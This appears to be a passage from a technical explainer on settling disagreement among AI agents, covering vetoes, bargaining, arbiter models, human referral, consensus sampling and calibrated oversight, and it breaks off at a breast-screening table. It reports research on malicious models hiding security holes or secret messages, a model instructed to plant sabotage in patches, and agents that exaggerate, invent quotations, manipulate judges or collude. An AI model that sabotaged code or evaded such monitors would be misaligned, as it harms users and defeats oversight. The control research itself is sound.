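A veto is less drastic than a strict order of priorities, because it rules out the unacceptable options and lets the agents with other goals choose among the rest. The house robot's hand-written program gave fires complete priority and scored less than half as much as negotiated W-learning, partly because the best behaviour interleaves goals, such as picking up dirt on the way to something else.

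Giving every agent a veto rarely works. With a limit of 5 for all three, the safety agent would veto A, the cost agent B and the speed agent C, leaving no options. False alarms also add up. If three agents each wrongly veto 10% of harmless changes, independently of one another, the shop will block 27% of them. Vetoes therefore suit a few serious harms, in systems with a safe fallback when every option is vetoed. Meta's RADAR has such a fallback, because a change it flags is not accepted automatically.

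### Bargaining between objectives

Sometimes different people have to agree on how a shared system will weigh their goals. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen, a Pareto-optimal system maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values, so they only have to bargain over the weights.

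Desai, Critch and Russell show in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that fixed weights are no longer enough when people have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan in advance, although one of them will get nothing.

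Desai and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal system has to work like this bet. At each step, the weight on a person's values is proportional to

starting weight × probability that the person gave to what the system has observed so far

Suppose two managers at the shop start with equal weights. One believes that 1% of orders will go through at an old price, and the other believes that 5% will. If exactly one of the next 100 orders does, that result is about 12 times as likely under the first manager's belief, so the first manager's weight rises to 92%. The system then relies more on the first manager's predictions and also does more of what that manager wants.

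Desai and colleagues tested this on a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed that the agent's moves always succeed, and the second believed that they fail 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves in a row. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given this no chance, so its weight fell to zero at once and could never recover. The researchers note that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation.

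The theorem suits two owners who knowingly accept such a bet. It suits the shop's safety agent less well, because a bad forecast by that agent shouldn't reduce customers' protection. The designer can avoid this problem by making the agents share their evidence and agree on a forecast first, which keeps the weights fixed. In either case, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so people still have to bargain over them.

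The result of a bargain also depends on what happens if it fails. If the shop holds the change back whenever its three agents cannot agree, the safety and cost agents have no reason to accept anything else, because that outcome, C, is already their first choice. But they might accept B in return for getting their way on a later change that matters more to them. Bargaining is therefore more useful when it covers many decisions.

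Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied related ideas to ethical theories. Their agents divide their confidence between several theories, such as utilitarianism, and the theories in effect vote on each action. One method limits the total votes each theory can cast, and another adjusts for how widely each theory's values vary. Comparing scales is especially difficult here, because there is no natural way to convert between the values of a theory that forbids lying and those of one that counts lives saved. A designer who adjusts for variation chooses to give the theories equal influence, which may be too much for a theory according to which little is at stake.

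### Language models with different objectives

The experiments with learned values used small agents in games and grid worlds, so it is uncertain how well their results carry over to language models. A model with written instructions to protect customers has no learned Q-value for each option. It can score each option from 0 to 10, but two models may use that range differently. If the difference varies from case to case, as it seemed to with the earnings-call scores mentioned earlier, multiplying each agent's scores by a fixed factor will not make them comparable.

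How strongly a model objects may also depend more on its instructions than on what is at stake, as with Qian's friendly and hostile models. An arbiter that gives control to the agent with the strongest objection could therefore favor the agent with the most forceful instructions. Training agents to get their way would make this worse, because they could learn to exaggerate, much as Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to invent quotations. In the shop's original table, the cost agent could give C the highest total by reporting 9 for it instead of 6.

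It is probably safer to ask each agent for a forecast in units that an engineer can check, and to have people decide how to weigh the outcomes against each other. Suppose the speed agent estimates that releasing the change everywhere will bring in 10 extra orders for every 10,000, each with a profit of £5. The safety agent estimates that one order in 10,000 will be wrongly charged at an old price. Leaving other costs aside, the release is worthwhile if a wrong charge does less than £50 of harm, counting lost trust as well as the refund. If another agent expects three wrong charges instead of one, the limit falls to about £17, and the shop can test which forecast is right. The people who run the shop still have to decide how much harm a wrong charge does.

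## Using an arbiter model to pick or merge answers

Unlike an arbiter that adds up scores, a language model can read the reasons behind them, so designers often give it the agents' full answers and let it decide. It can select one answer, merge several into a new one, or gather evidence on the disputed point before choosing. In the shop, an arbiter that merges might combine parts of several proposed fixes into new code, and one that gathers evidence might change a price, place a test order and check what the customer pays.

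### What selecting and merging can gain

An arbiter that only selects cannot exceed best-of-set accuracy. If at least one agent is right on 94% of changes, and the arbiter picks a right answer in 90% of those cases, the system is right on 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6% of changes. An arbiter that merges can also be right when every agent is wrong. Its accuracy is

b × k + (1 − b) × d

where b is the best-of-set accuracy, k is how often the arbiter ends up right when at least one agent was, and d is how often it ends up right when none was. *LLM-Blender* (2023) proposed merging as a way past the limit on selection. In that system, one model ranks the candidates by comparing them in pairs, and another writes a new response from the top few.

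Merging can also lower k, because the new answer may drop a correct one or combine parts that don't work together. Suppose one agent fixes the shop's price fault by making checkout look up the current price, and another by clearing the stored price whenever the shop changes it. Either fix works alone, but a merged version with the first agent's storage code and the second agent's checkout code would contain neither fix and would charge old prices again.

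*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) measured both effects. A model read four earlier solutions to a problem, each cut off at its first answer, and wrote a new solution. The table compares the result with a vote among the four and with an attempt that did not use them.

| Right answers among the four | Vote | Merging | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
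| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | Lower than merging, but not reliably |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | About 60% |

Merging sometimes found the right answer when all four candidates were wrong, but a fresh attempt did so more often, so reading them seems to have misled the model. Merging was most useful when exactly one candidate was right, since that answer usually loses a vote. The vote's lead in the last row could be due to chance, as the vote did better on ten problems and worse on four.

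At these rates, whether voting or merging scores higher depends on how often the agents are right. If two or more are right on 85% of problems, only one on 10% and none on 5%, voting scores 83.2% and merging 82.9%. If those shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, voting scores 60.7% and merging 69.8%.

The model that gives the best answers on its own may not be the best at merging answers. *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System with Retrieval-based Selection and Exploration-Exploitation-Driven Enhancement* (2025) tested six models at merging. Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 8% on MMLU-Pro when each answered alone, but Llama did 4% better when merging. Designers should therefore test candidate arbiters on the task they will perform.

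### An arbiter for agents that use websites

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested arbiters that pick among candidate actions. The agents carry out multi-step tasks on websites, where one bad click can ruin the remaining steps. At every step, the software sampled several candidate actions from one model, gpt-oss-120b, which could choose among eight kinds of action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, or stopping with an answer. A language model then grouped the candidates that meant the same thing, such as stopping with "N/A" and stopping with "Not found". It was instructed to keep doubtful cases apart.

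Under the simplest rule, the software carried out the most common action. The alternative was to send one action from each group to an arbiter, along with the user's goal, the earlier actions and the current page. The arbiter, which was the same model as the agents, wrote out its reasoning, picked an action by number and stated its confidence. Lee and colleagues' formula includes the vote counts in the arbiter's inputs, but their published instructions do not, so the arbiter may have chosen without them.

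The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with five candidates per step. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that software can check. Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on real websites, and a language model judges success.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One action, no vote | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| Vote | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| One arbiter at every step | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| Ten arbiters at every step, then a vote among them | 44.6 | 30.7 |

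The arbiter clearly beat the vote on Online-Mind2Web but only barely on WebArena-Lite. The vote did badly on Online-Mind2Web and fell to 15.1% with 20 candidates, probably because votes were split among actions that differed only in wording. Merging did no better than selecting. On WebArena-Lite, a method that repeatedly rewrote the candidates scored 43.6% with up to 80 model calls per step, while a single arbiter choosing among ten candidates scored 44.0% with 11 calls.

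Lee and colleagues then looked at when the arbiter went wrong. In one task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of the ten candidate actions were to scroll down, which was correct, but the arbiter chose to click "Pantry Staples" and the run failed. Across 495 runs, the agent completed 46.9% of tasks when the arbiter never overruled a large majority (a margin above 0.7), 36.6% when it overruled one once, and 29.6% when it did so more often. This doesn't prove that overruling caused the failures, because harder tasks may lead to more overruling.

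Lee and colleagues compared an arbiter with voting, grouping tasks by the average entropy of the votes, which measures how divided the agents were. The arbiter completed 4.4% fewer tasks than voting when the agents largely agreed, and 4% to 6% more when they were divided.

### Calling the arbiter only on divided cases

An arbiter can help on some cases and do harm on others. Suppose the earlier panel of five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, is given an arbiter that is right 80% of the time however they vote. A three-to-two majority is right in 70% of cases, so the arbiter improves on it. A four-to-one majority is right in 93% and a unanimous panel in 98.6%, so using the arbiter in those cases would lower accuracy. Overall, the vote alone is right 83.7% of the time and the arbiter alone 80%, while a system that calls the arbiter only on three-to-two splits is right 88.1% of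 the time.

Lee and colleagues' system, CATTS, applies this idea at each step:

if U ≤ τ, carry out the most common action; if U > τ, call the arbiter

U is either the entropy of the votes or one minus the margin, and τ is a threshold the designer chooses. With the margin version and τ = 0.5, the shop would call the arbiter on a three-to-two split, where U is 0.8, but not on a four-to-one split, where U is 0.4.

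The best setting scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and used 12% fewer tokens than the vote. On Online-Mind2Web, the best setting scored 32.0%, which was 4.6 points above calling the arbiter at every step. It was also 11.8 points above the vote, but the vote did worse on this benchmark than taking a single action.

These results overstate the gain because Lee and colleagues picked the best thresholds on the test tasks. The average WebArena-Lite score across all the thresholds they tried was 45.6%, 2.4 points above the vote. When they chose the threshold using a tenth of the tasks, scores were on average 1.0 to 1.8 points lower than with the best threshold. Each threshold's WebArena-Lite score also corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, which suggests that each was run only once. If so, the best threshold completed only about nine more tasks than the vote.

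CATTS also did best of the three methods with other models. With a Qwen3.5 model, it scored 40.6%, compared with 34.5% for the vote and 35.8% for an arbiter at every step. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 44.0%, 42.2% and 43.2%. The rule probably helps, but often by only a few percentage points.

It also relies on agreement being good evidence that an answer is right. In the earlier example of five agents that share an answer half the time, a unanimous panel is right in only 74% of cases. An arbiter that is right 80% of the time and does not share the agents' errors should therefore review unanimous verdicts too. Lee and colleagues' arbiter was the same model as the agents and read the same page, so it had little to add when they agreed. Their result may not carry over to an arbiter with better information.

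### Arbiters that gather evidence

An arbiter can get better information by testing the claim in dispute. *ORBITER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that predicts which waiting order a courier will collect next. Nine predictors, including simple rules and neural networks, first rank the orders. Software then writes a report on their disagreement. The report lists every predictor's first choice and adds orders that many predictors rank highly. To find these, the software scores each order by summing 1/rank over the nine lists. An order ranked second on all nine lists scores 4.5, while one ranked first on three lists and tenth on six scores 3.6. The report also names a leading candidate, its main rival and the trade-off between them.

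A language model then chooses tools to compare these candidates. In each call, the model must name the candidate, the rival and the result that would change the comparison. The results mark a candidate as supported, contradicted or, if they conflict, contested. When the model proposes a decision, a separate critic can approve it, reject it or ask for another test, but cannot propose an order itself. The critic may approve only a listed candidate that has supporting evidence and an answer to its strongest rival.

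In one case from Shanghai, a courier had 18 orders waiting. Six predictors chose Order 1, which was 376 metres away and due in eight minutes. Two chose Order 2, which was 62 metres away with two hours to spare, and one chose another order. All nine had Order 2 in their top three. One tool confirmed that Order 1 was urgent, a second found that Order 2 was in a denser group of orders, and a third calculated that collecting Order 2 first would add 13 metres and still reach Order 1 in under four minutes. ORBITER chose Order 2, as the courier had.

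Li and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.2% in four cities over the predictor with the best average. ORBITER's accuracy was 2.5 to 4 percentage points higher than that of the best predictor in each city, for example 53.5% against 50.5% in Shanghai. They give no test-set size or margin of error, but all their accuracy figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 decisions per city. ORBITER's lead would then be five to eight decisions per city. The test measures whether ORBITER predicts what couriers did, which may not have been the best choice.

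When Li and colleagues replaced the language model and its tools with a weighted combination of the predictors' scores, accuracy fell by 6.1% in relative terms. When they removed the predictors and left the model with the tools, it fell by 38%. The arbiter therefore improved accuracy, but most of the accuracy came from the predictors it was judging between. Removing the critic reduced accuracy by only about 1%.

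*From Retrieval to Reasoning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design, PhenoAIR, to work out from images of treated cells how drugs act. One agent interprets the images and another the drug's chemical structure, and both update a shared record of the evidence for each explanation. Fixed rules choose the next check. At the end, the arbiter reads the record and chooses an explanation, and software blocks any choice that lacks enough support. With GPT-5.1, PhenoAIR was right on 62.6% of 200 drugs, compared with 39.1% for a single agent with the same tools.

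Chen and colleagues also tested whether the evidence affected the answers. For 100 drugs with informative images, they replaced each drug's image evidence with another drug's. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 53.6%. A designer could run the same test on any arbiter meant to weigh evidence. If the shop swapped the results of its test orders between changes and the verdicts stayed the same, the arbiter would not be using those results.

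### An arbiter with a fixed safety rule

Some conflicts leave no time to gather evidence, or involve a harm that the designer doesn't want an arbiter to trade away. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a smart home in which agents for safety, security, health, energy and other concerns send commands to the same devices. For example, the security agent may want to lock a door that the safety agent wants to open because of smoke. When commands conflict, the system works through four rules:

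1. If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model decides, using the commands, sensor readings, agents' priorities and residents' preferences.
3. If the model fails to decide, software scores each agent on its record and priority, and the highest score wins.
4. If that fails too, the agent with the highest priority wins.

The score in the third rule is

0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

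Suppose the energy agent has had 90% of its commands accepted and 40% of them caused conflicts. With a priority of 0.6, it scores 0.67. A climate agent with 95% accepted, 10% in conflict and a priority of 0.5 scores 0.74 and wins. The formula gives a higher score to an agent whose past commands were accepted, whether or not they were right.

Residents can change the priorities of the security, privacy, energy and climate agents, but not the safety agent's. The devices follow separate rules to respond to smoke, gas and floods without waiting for any agent, so they still protect the home if the language model fails.

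The evaluation gives little evidence about the quality of the arbiter's decisions. It took place in a simulated home with models from one provider, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Rangila and colleagues report that the system accepted 99% to 100% of the agents' decisions, but acceptance doesn't show that a decision was correct. They also report that it resolved every conflict, which the last rule is meant to ensure. They don't say how many conflicts occurred or how often the system chose the right command. They also don't measure how often the safety agent raises a false alarm, which matters because no other agent can overrule it.

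### How an arbiter can be biased

A model may favour its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, report that leading models can often recognise their own text without a label. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the preference, but the preference returned when they removed the differences in style more completely. They suggest that models also recognise their own work by its meaning.

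Other work suggests that labels are part of the problem. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list and then rate the choices. The judges showed no preference for their own choices when they did not know who had made them. They gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had really made them.

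Some studies may also overstate the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated it against a corrected baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell from 46.6% to 18.9% for a small Qwen model, and from 29.4% to 4.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The remaining 4.4% could be due to chance. A model that gets a problem wrong may find the same wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it, which can look like a preference for its own work. For the same reason, an arbiter might favour answers from closely related models, but these experiments do not test that directly.

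The order and length of the answers can also influence the arbiter. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists both among the known biases of models that judge text. Later answers had more influence in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on discussion, which suggests that the effect of order can be large.

Errors that the arbiter shares with the agents are harder to remove. If the shop's arbiter makes the same mistake about how checkout works as the three agents that approve the change, it will approve the change too, even if the answers are unnamed and in random order. The shop can check for this by running the arbiter on past changes with known outcomes and counting how often it picks a correct minority's answer and how often it overrules a correct majority.

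### Checks on the arbiter

Removing the agents' names from the answers, including any label that marks one as the arbiter's own, takes almost no effort. Style or content may still identify the author, so an arbiter that wrote none of the answers is safer.

To check for order effects, the designer can ask the arbiter to compare two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Suppose the arbiter picks whichever answer comes last in 30% of cases, and in the rest picks the right answer 80% of the time regardless of order. A single call with the answers in random order is then right 71% of the time. With two calls, the verdict changes in the 30% of cases decided by position, so the designer can tell that the arbiter has given no reason to prefer either answer. In the remaining cases, the verdict is right 80% of the time. With more than two answers, the designer can shuffle them several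 times and count how often the arbiter picks each one.

Requiring the arbiter to choose from a list prevents it from inventing an answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) adopted this rule because a model free to merge answers tended to solve the problem again and return a new, often wrong, answer. Its arbiter receives the attempts in random order and returns the number of one, and the software copies that attempt's answer unchanged. An arbiter restricted in this way cannot return a right answer that no agent found, and it has to pick a bad answer when all of them are bad, unless the list includes "none of these". PhenoAIR has such an option for drugs that seem to work in a way its reference data do not cover.

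The arbiter should also record the view it rejected. Rangila and colleagues' smart home logs the conflicting commands and the reason for the decision. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a system for business decisions that tracks whether each objection is open, answered, rejected with a reason, accepted as a remaining risk, or deferred by a person. Objections that are open or accepted as risks go into a minority report, with their evidence and the conditions under which they would change the recommendation. In a trial on 12 invented cases, an early version reached a valid decision in six and abstained in the other six. The trial did not test whether minority reports lead to better decisions.

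If the shop's arbiter approves the change, its minority report could cite the line of code that charges the stored price. It could also include the condition under which the objection would no longer apply, which is that a test order placed just after a price change is charged the new price. An engineer could then settle the objection by running that test, without reading all five reviews.

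## Abstaining or referring the decision to a human

When agents disagree, a system can refer the case to a person instead of settling it itself, or abstain if nobody is available. Suppose the shop has two agents review 10,000 changes and sends an engineer every change on which they disagree. If they disagree on 12% and the engineer takes five minutes per change, the engineer spends 100 hours reviewing 1,200 changes.

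The shop can measure what it gets in return by coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides without a person, and by the error rate among those cases. Coverage here is 88%. If each agent is wrong on 10% of changes and both are wrong on 4%, then 400 of the 8,800 changes that nobody reviews, or 4.5%, get the wrong verdict. The engineer sees the other 600 of the first agent's 1,000 mistakes.

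If the agents' errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of changes. The engineer would need 150 hours, but only 100 errors would escape review.

### Setting a referral threshold

Referral is worthwhile when the expected cost of accepting the system's verdict is higher than the expected cost of asking a person. Let p be the chance that the verdict is wrong, C the cost of a wrong verdict, r the cost of the review, d the cost of the delay, and h the chance that the reviewer gets this kind of case wrong. The designer should refer the case if p × C is greater than r + d + h × C, or equivalently if

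p > h + (r + d) / C

Suppose a review costs the shop £5, the delay costs £15, a wrong verdict costs £250, and the engineer is wrong 2% of the time. The threshold is then 0.02 + 20/250, or 10%. The table applies this threshold to two of the earlier five-agent panels, one with independent errors and one whose agents share an answer half the time.

| Vote | Independent: share of changes | Independent: error rate | Half-shared: share of changes | Half-shared: error rate |
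|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 1.4% | 59% | 26% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 7.3% | 19% | 7.3% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 30% | 22% | 30% |

With independent agents, the shop should refer only the three-to-two splits. Coverage is then 56%, and the error rate among the unreferred changes is 5.5%, compared with 16.3% if the shop refers nothing. If a wrong verdict costs £1,000, the threshold falls to 4% and the shop should also refer the four-to-one votes, which reduces the error rate to 1.4% and coverage to 17%. The threshold never falls below the engineer's own error rate of 2%, however much a wrong verdict costs, so the shop should never refer a unanimous verdict.

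The half-shared panel needs a different rule. At the 10% threshold, the shop should accept four-to-one votes and refer unanimous votes and three-to-two splits. A four-to-one vote is safer than a unanimous one here because it is possible only when the agents have voted independently. Real panels will rarely be this simple, but a designer should still measure the error rate for each tally on past cases with known outcomes, because a larger majority is not always safer.

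A wrong approval costs the shop more than a needless delay, so the threshold for referring a decision to the engineer should be lower for approvals than for rejections. If the engineer has only 40 hours, the shop can review 480 changes and should choose those where a review saves the most. If there is no engineer, the shop should abstain when the expected cost of a wrong approval, p × C, exceeds the cost of leaving the change unreleased.

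### Letting an agent call for a human

Instead of setting a threshold on the votes, the designer can let one agent decide when to involve a person. Arbital's *Handling errors with arguments*, a proposal by Paul Christiano, sets out such a design for controlling a robot. One agent proposes an action and a second may challenge it. If there is no challenge, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the agents argue before a human, who decides whether the proposal was close to the best available. The agents receive these payoffs:

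| | Proposer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge fails | 1 | −1 |
| Challenge succeeds | −1 | 1 |

After a successful challenge, the process starts again to find another action.

A challenger that expects to win with probability q gains 2q − 1 on average by objecting, so objecting is worthwhile only if q is above one half. In the shop, a challenger that gives a change a 30% chance of being faulty would have no reason to object, although by the cost calculation that change should be referred to a human. Cutting the penalty for a failed challenge to 0.1 would make objecting worthwhile at any probability above about 9%. However, Christiano's proof assumes that the two agents' payoffs add up to zero whenever they argue.

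The proof limits the number of human decisions by limiting each agent's regret, which is how far its total payoff falls short of what the intended behaviour would have earned. Suppose neither agent's regret ever exceeds 20 points. The proposer could have earned 1 point every time by proposing good actions and defending them. It falls 2 points short of that each time it loses an argument, so it can lose at most 10. The challenger could have earned 0 by never objecting, so its failed challenges can outnumber its successful ones by at most 20. Since it succeeds at most 10 times, it fails at most 30 times. The human therefore settles at most 40 arguments, however many decisions the robot makes.

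The challenger could still miss about 20 bad actions within its allowance. To prevent this, Christiano gives it 20 chances to object to each action, so that missing a single bad action all 20 times would use up the whole allowance. He pictures the challenger as a collection of programs, at least 5% of which behave sensibly, so 20 random draws would have a good chance of including a sensible one. If exactly 5% do, that chance is 64%, and it takes about 60 draws to reach 95%.

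If the challenger thinks for as long as the proposer, examining every action 20 times makes the system about 20 times slower, which Christiano thinks is probably unacceptable. The challenger could save time by checking every action for immediate, irreversible harm and examining only a few in full. It could also ask the proposer to justify an action, and go to the human only if the justification is unconvincing.

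The design also depends on two strong assumptions. The proposer must always be able to find and defend a nearly optimal action, and the challenger must be able to find an argument that convinces the human against any much worse action. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano later described are a reason to doubt both.

Either agent might also manipulate the human. Christiano therefore adds a pair of watchdog agents, which are less able to manipulate because they are less capable or can say less. One may accuse a debater of making a malicious statement, and the other may defend the statement. He assumes that the accuser can expose every malicious statement and that the defender can protect every innocent one. Each pair of watchdogs needs its own pair of watchdogs, and so on down to agents simple enough for the human to judge without help.

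Regret may also not stay at 20. In reinforcement learning generally, it grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the regret limit is B and the challenger gets B chances to object to each of N actions, there are B × N episodes. Then B = √(B × N), so B = N, and the human might have to settle every decision. Christiano gives reasons to expect slower growth here, such as a clear gap between good and bad actions, but does not prove it.

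Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* extends the idea to ten agents, of which perhaps one or two are helpful. Any agent may propose an action, any other may challenge it, and they stake points on what the human would conclude after hearing them out. The human then focuses on the claims the agents disagree about most. Christiano says he does not know whether this would work, and that collusion becomes a significant concern if the agents care only about points.

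### Abstaining when models do not overlap

Some faults are impossible to find by inspection, so sending the output to a person would not help. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the examples of an image that hides a secret message and a long program with a deliberate security hole. Its method uses the probability that each of several models would produce the output. If one model is malicious but another would have produced the same output with similar probability, the output is unlikely to be part of the malicious model's plan.

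The designer has k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The software picks a model at random, has it produce an output, and calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to that output. It accepts the output with probability

average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

If it rejects the output, it tries again with a new one. After R rejections it abstains.

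Suppose the shop has three models each write a fix for the price fault and assumes that two of the models are safe. The first two models write fixes a and b, which both work safely. The third model is malicious, and its fix, u, contains a hidden security hole.

| Fix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance that a round proposes it | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a round returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
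| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The two smallest probabilities for fix a are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The average of all three is 0.4, so the software accepts the fix 75% of the time. For fix u, the two smallest are zero, so the software always rejects it. Each round returns a fix half the time. With R = 3, the system abstains 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. It returns fix a 52.5% of the time, fix b 35%, and fix u never. Picking a model at random and using its output would return u 30% of the time.

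Safe models will usually have some small chance of producing an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system's chance of returning one is at most

R × average risk of the s safest models

In any round, the chance of returning a particular output equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average among the safe models. If a malicious model proposes u more often, it also raises the average of all k probabilities, so each proposal of u is less likely to be accepted. If the two safe models each produce something unsafe once in 1,000 times, the risk over three rounds is at most 3 in 1,000. Ten rounds would cut abstention in the example to 0.1% but raise the bound on risk to 10 in 1,000. The bound holds for every set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

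The abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of rounds and Z is the chance that a round returns something (0.5 in the example). The rate depends on how much the safe models overlap. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between two models by taking the smaller of the models' probabilities for each output and adding these up. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the method guarantees only that the system abstains at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 73% with three rounds.

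Real models may overlap far less than that. Two good programmers rarely write the same 200 lines, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. The system would then abstain almost every time. The method is better suited to short, tightly specified outputs, such as an approve-or-reject verdict, but little can be hidden in outputs like these.

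Kalai and colleagues' image experiment avoided this difficulty. Two of its three sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

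*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and becomes vulnerable when someone manipulates the unsafe models. It proposes a variant that always returns an output. After R rejections, the variant takes the s rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave to each, and returns the output with the highest total. The paper reports that the variant was safer in its experiments, but the variant does worse in the shop example. Whenever u is one of the two outputs left at the end, it has the highest total, because the malicious model gives it a probability of 0.9. The variant would return u about 8% of the time, when the original would have abstained.

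### Weighing objections against a cautious default

A system can also respond to disagreement by acting more cautiously. Calibrated Collective Oversight, or CCO, is a method from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A main agent scores several possible actions by how useful they are. One of the actions is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Other agents, the overseers, then score every action, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

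usefulness − λ × total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the default

A higher λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose the main agent scores full release of the shop's change at 1.0, release for product pages only at 0.6, and holding it back, which is the default, at 0.2. The overseers' scores for full release differ from their scores for the default by a total of 1.0, and their scores for partial release differ by a total of 0.2. The system chooses full release at λ = 0.3, partial release at λ = 1, and the default at λ = 3. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action. But because the formula counts differences in either direction, it also penalises an action that every overseer considers safer than the default.

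The system adjusts λ as it learns what happened. After each decision, it adds

η × (harm − α)

where harm runs from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless decisions to cancel out one harmful one, which is a rate of one in 20, or 5%.

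Overman and Bayati prove that if λ starts at zero, the average harm over n decisions is at most

α + (λ* / η + 1) / n

where λ* is the level of caution at which the system always picks the default. If λ* is 2, the extra term is 7.7 percentage points after 100 decisions and 0.8 after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. It requires a default that never does harm, overseers whose scores always separate the other actions from the default, and accurate reports of harm. Late reports weaken the bound only slightly if the delay has a limit.

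Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, they told it to hide a security fault in the most thorough patch. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as the overseers. Each run saw the patch and four randomly chosen files. The default was the lowest-effort patch, which never contained a planted fault.

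| Method | Patches with a planted fault | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted faults stayed close to the target, so the adjustment of λ worked, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Choosing the thorough patch at random 9% of the time and the default otherwise would also have kept the fault rate at 5% and solved about 13.5% of the issues. CCO solved two or three more issues out of 300 than this random choice would have, and about four more at α = 0.25.

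Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a majority vote whose acceptance threshold adjusted in a similar way. The two methods had similar fault rates while the rate of sabotage was steady. When sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% of cases, the vote let through far more faults than the target allowed, while CCO stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

In a text-based game with ethical choices, CCO with a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2%, but the average reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

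Overman and Bayati say that CCO, which controls a long-run average, is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The system also cannot adjust λ for harms that nobody reports. In the shop, wrong charges that customers never notice would count as harmless decisions and make the system less cautious.

### A field case: breast screening

Breast screening in the UK has used disagreement to trigger referral since before AI. Two people read each woman's X-rays separately and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres send a case to arbitration only if the readers disagree, while others also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

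In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the second reader with an AI system from Google. They used past X-rays from 45,602 women at two London centres, one of each type. Pairs from a group of 22 experienced readers arbitrated the cases as they would in normal work. The study did not affect anyone's care, and the researchers knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

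| | Arbitrates disagreements only: two humans | Human and AI | Arbitrates all recalls: two humans | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
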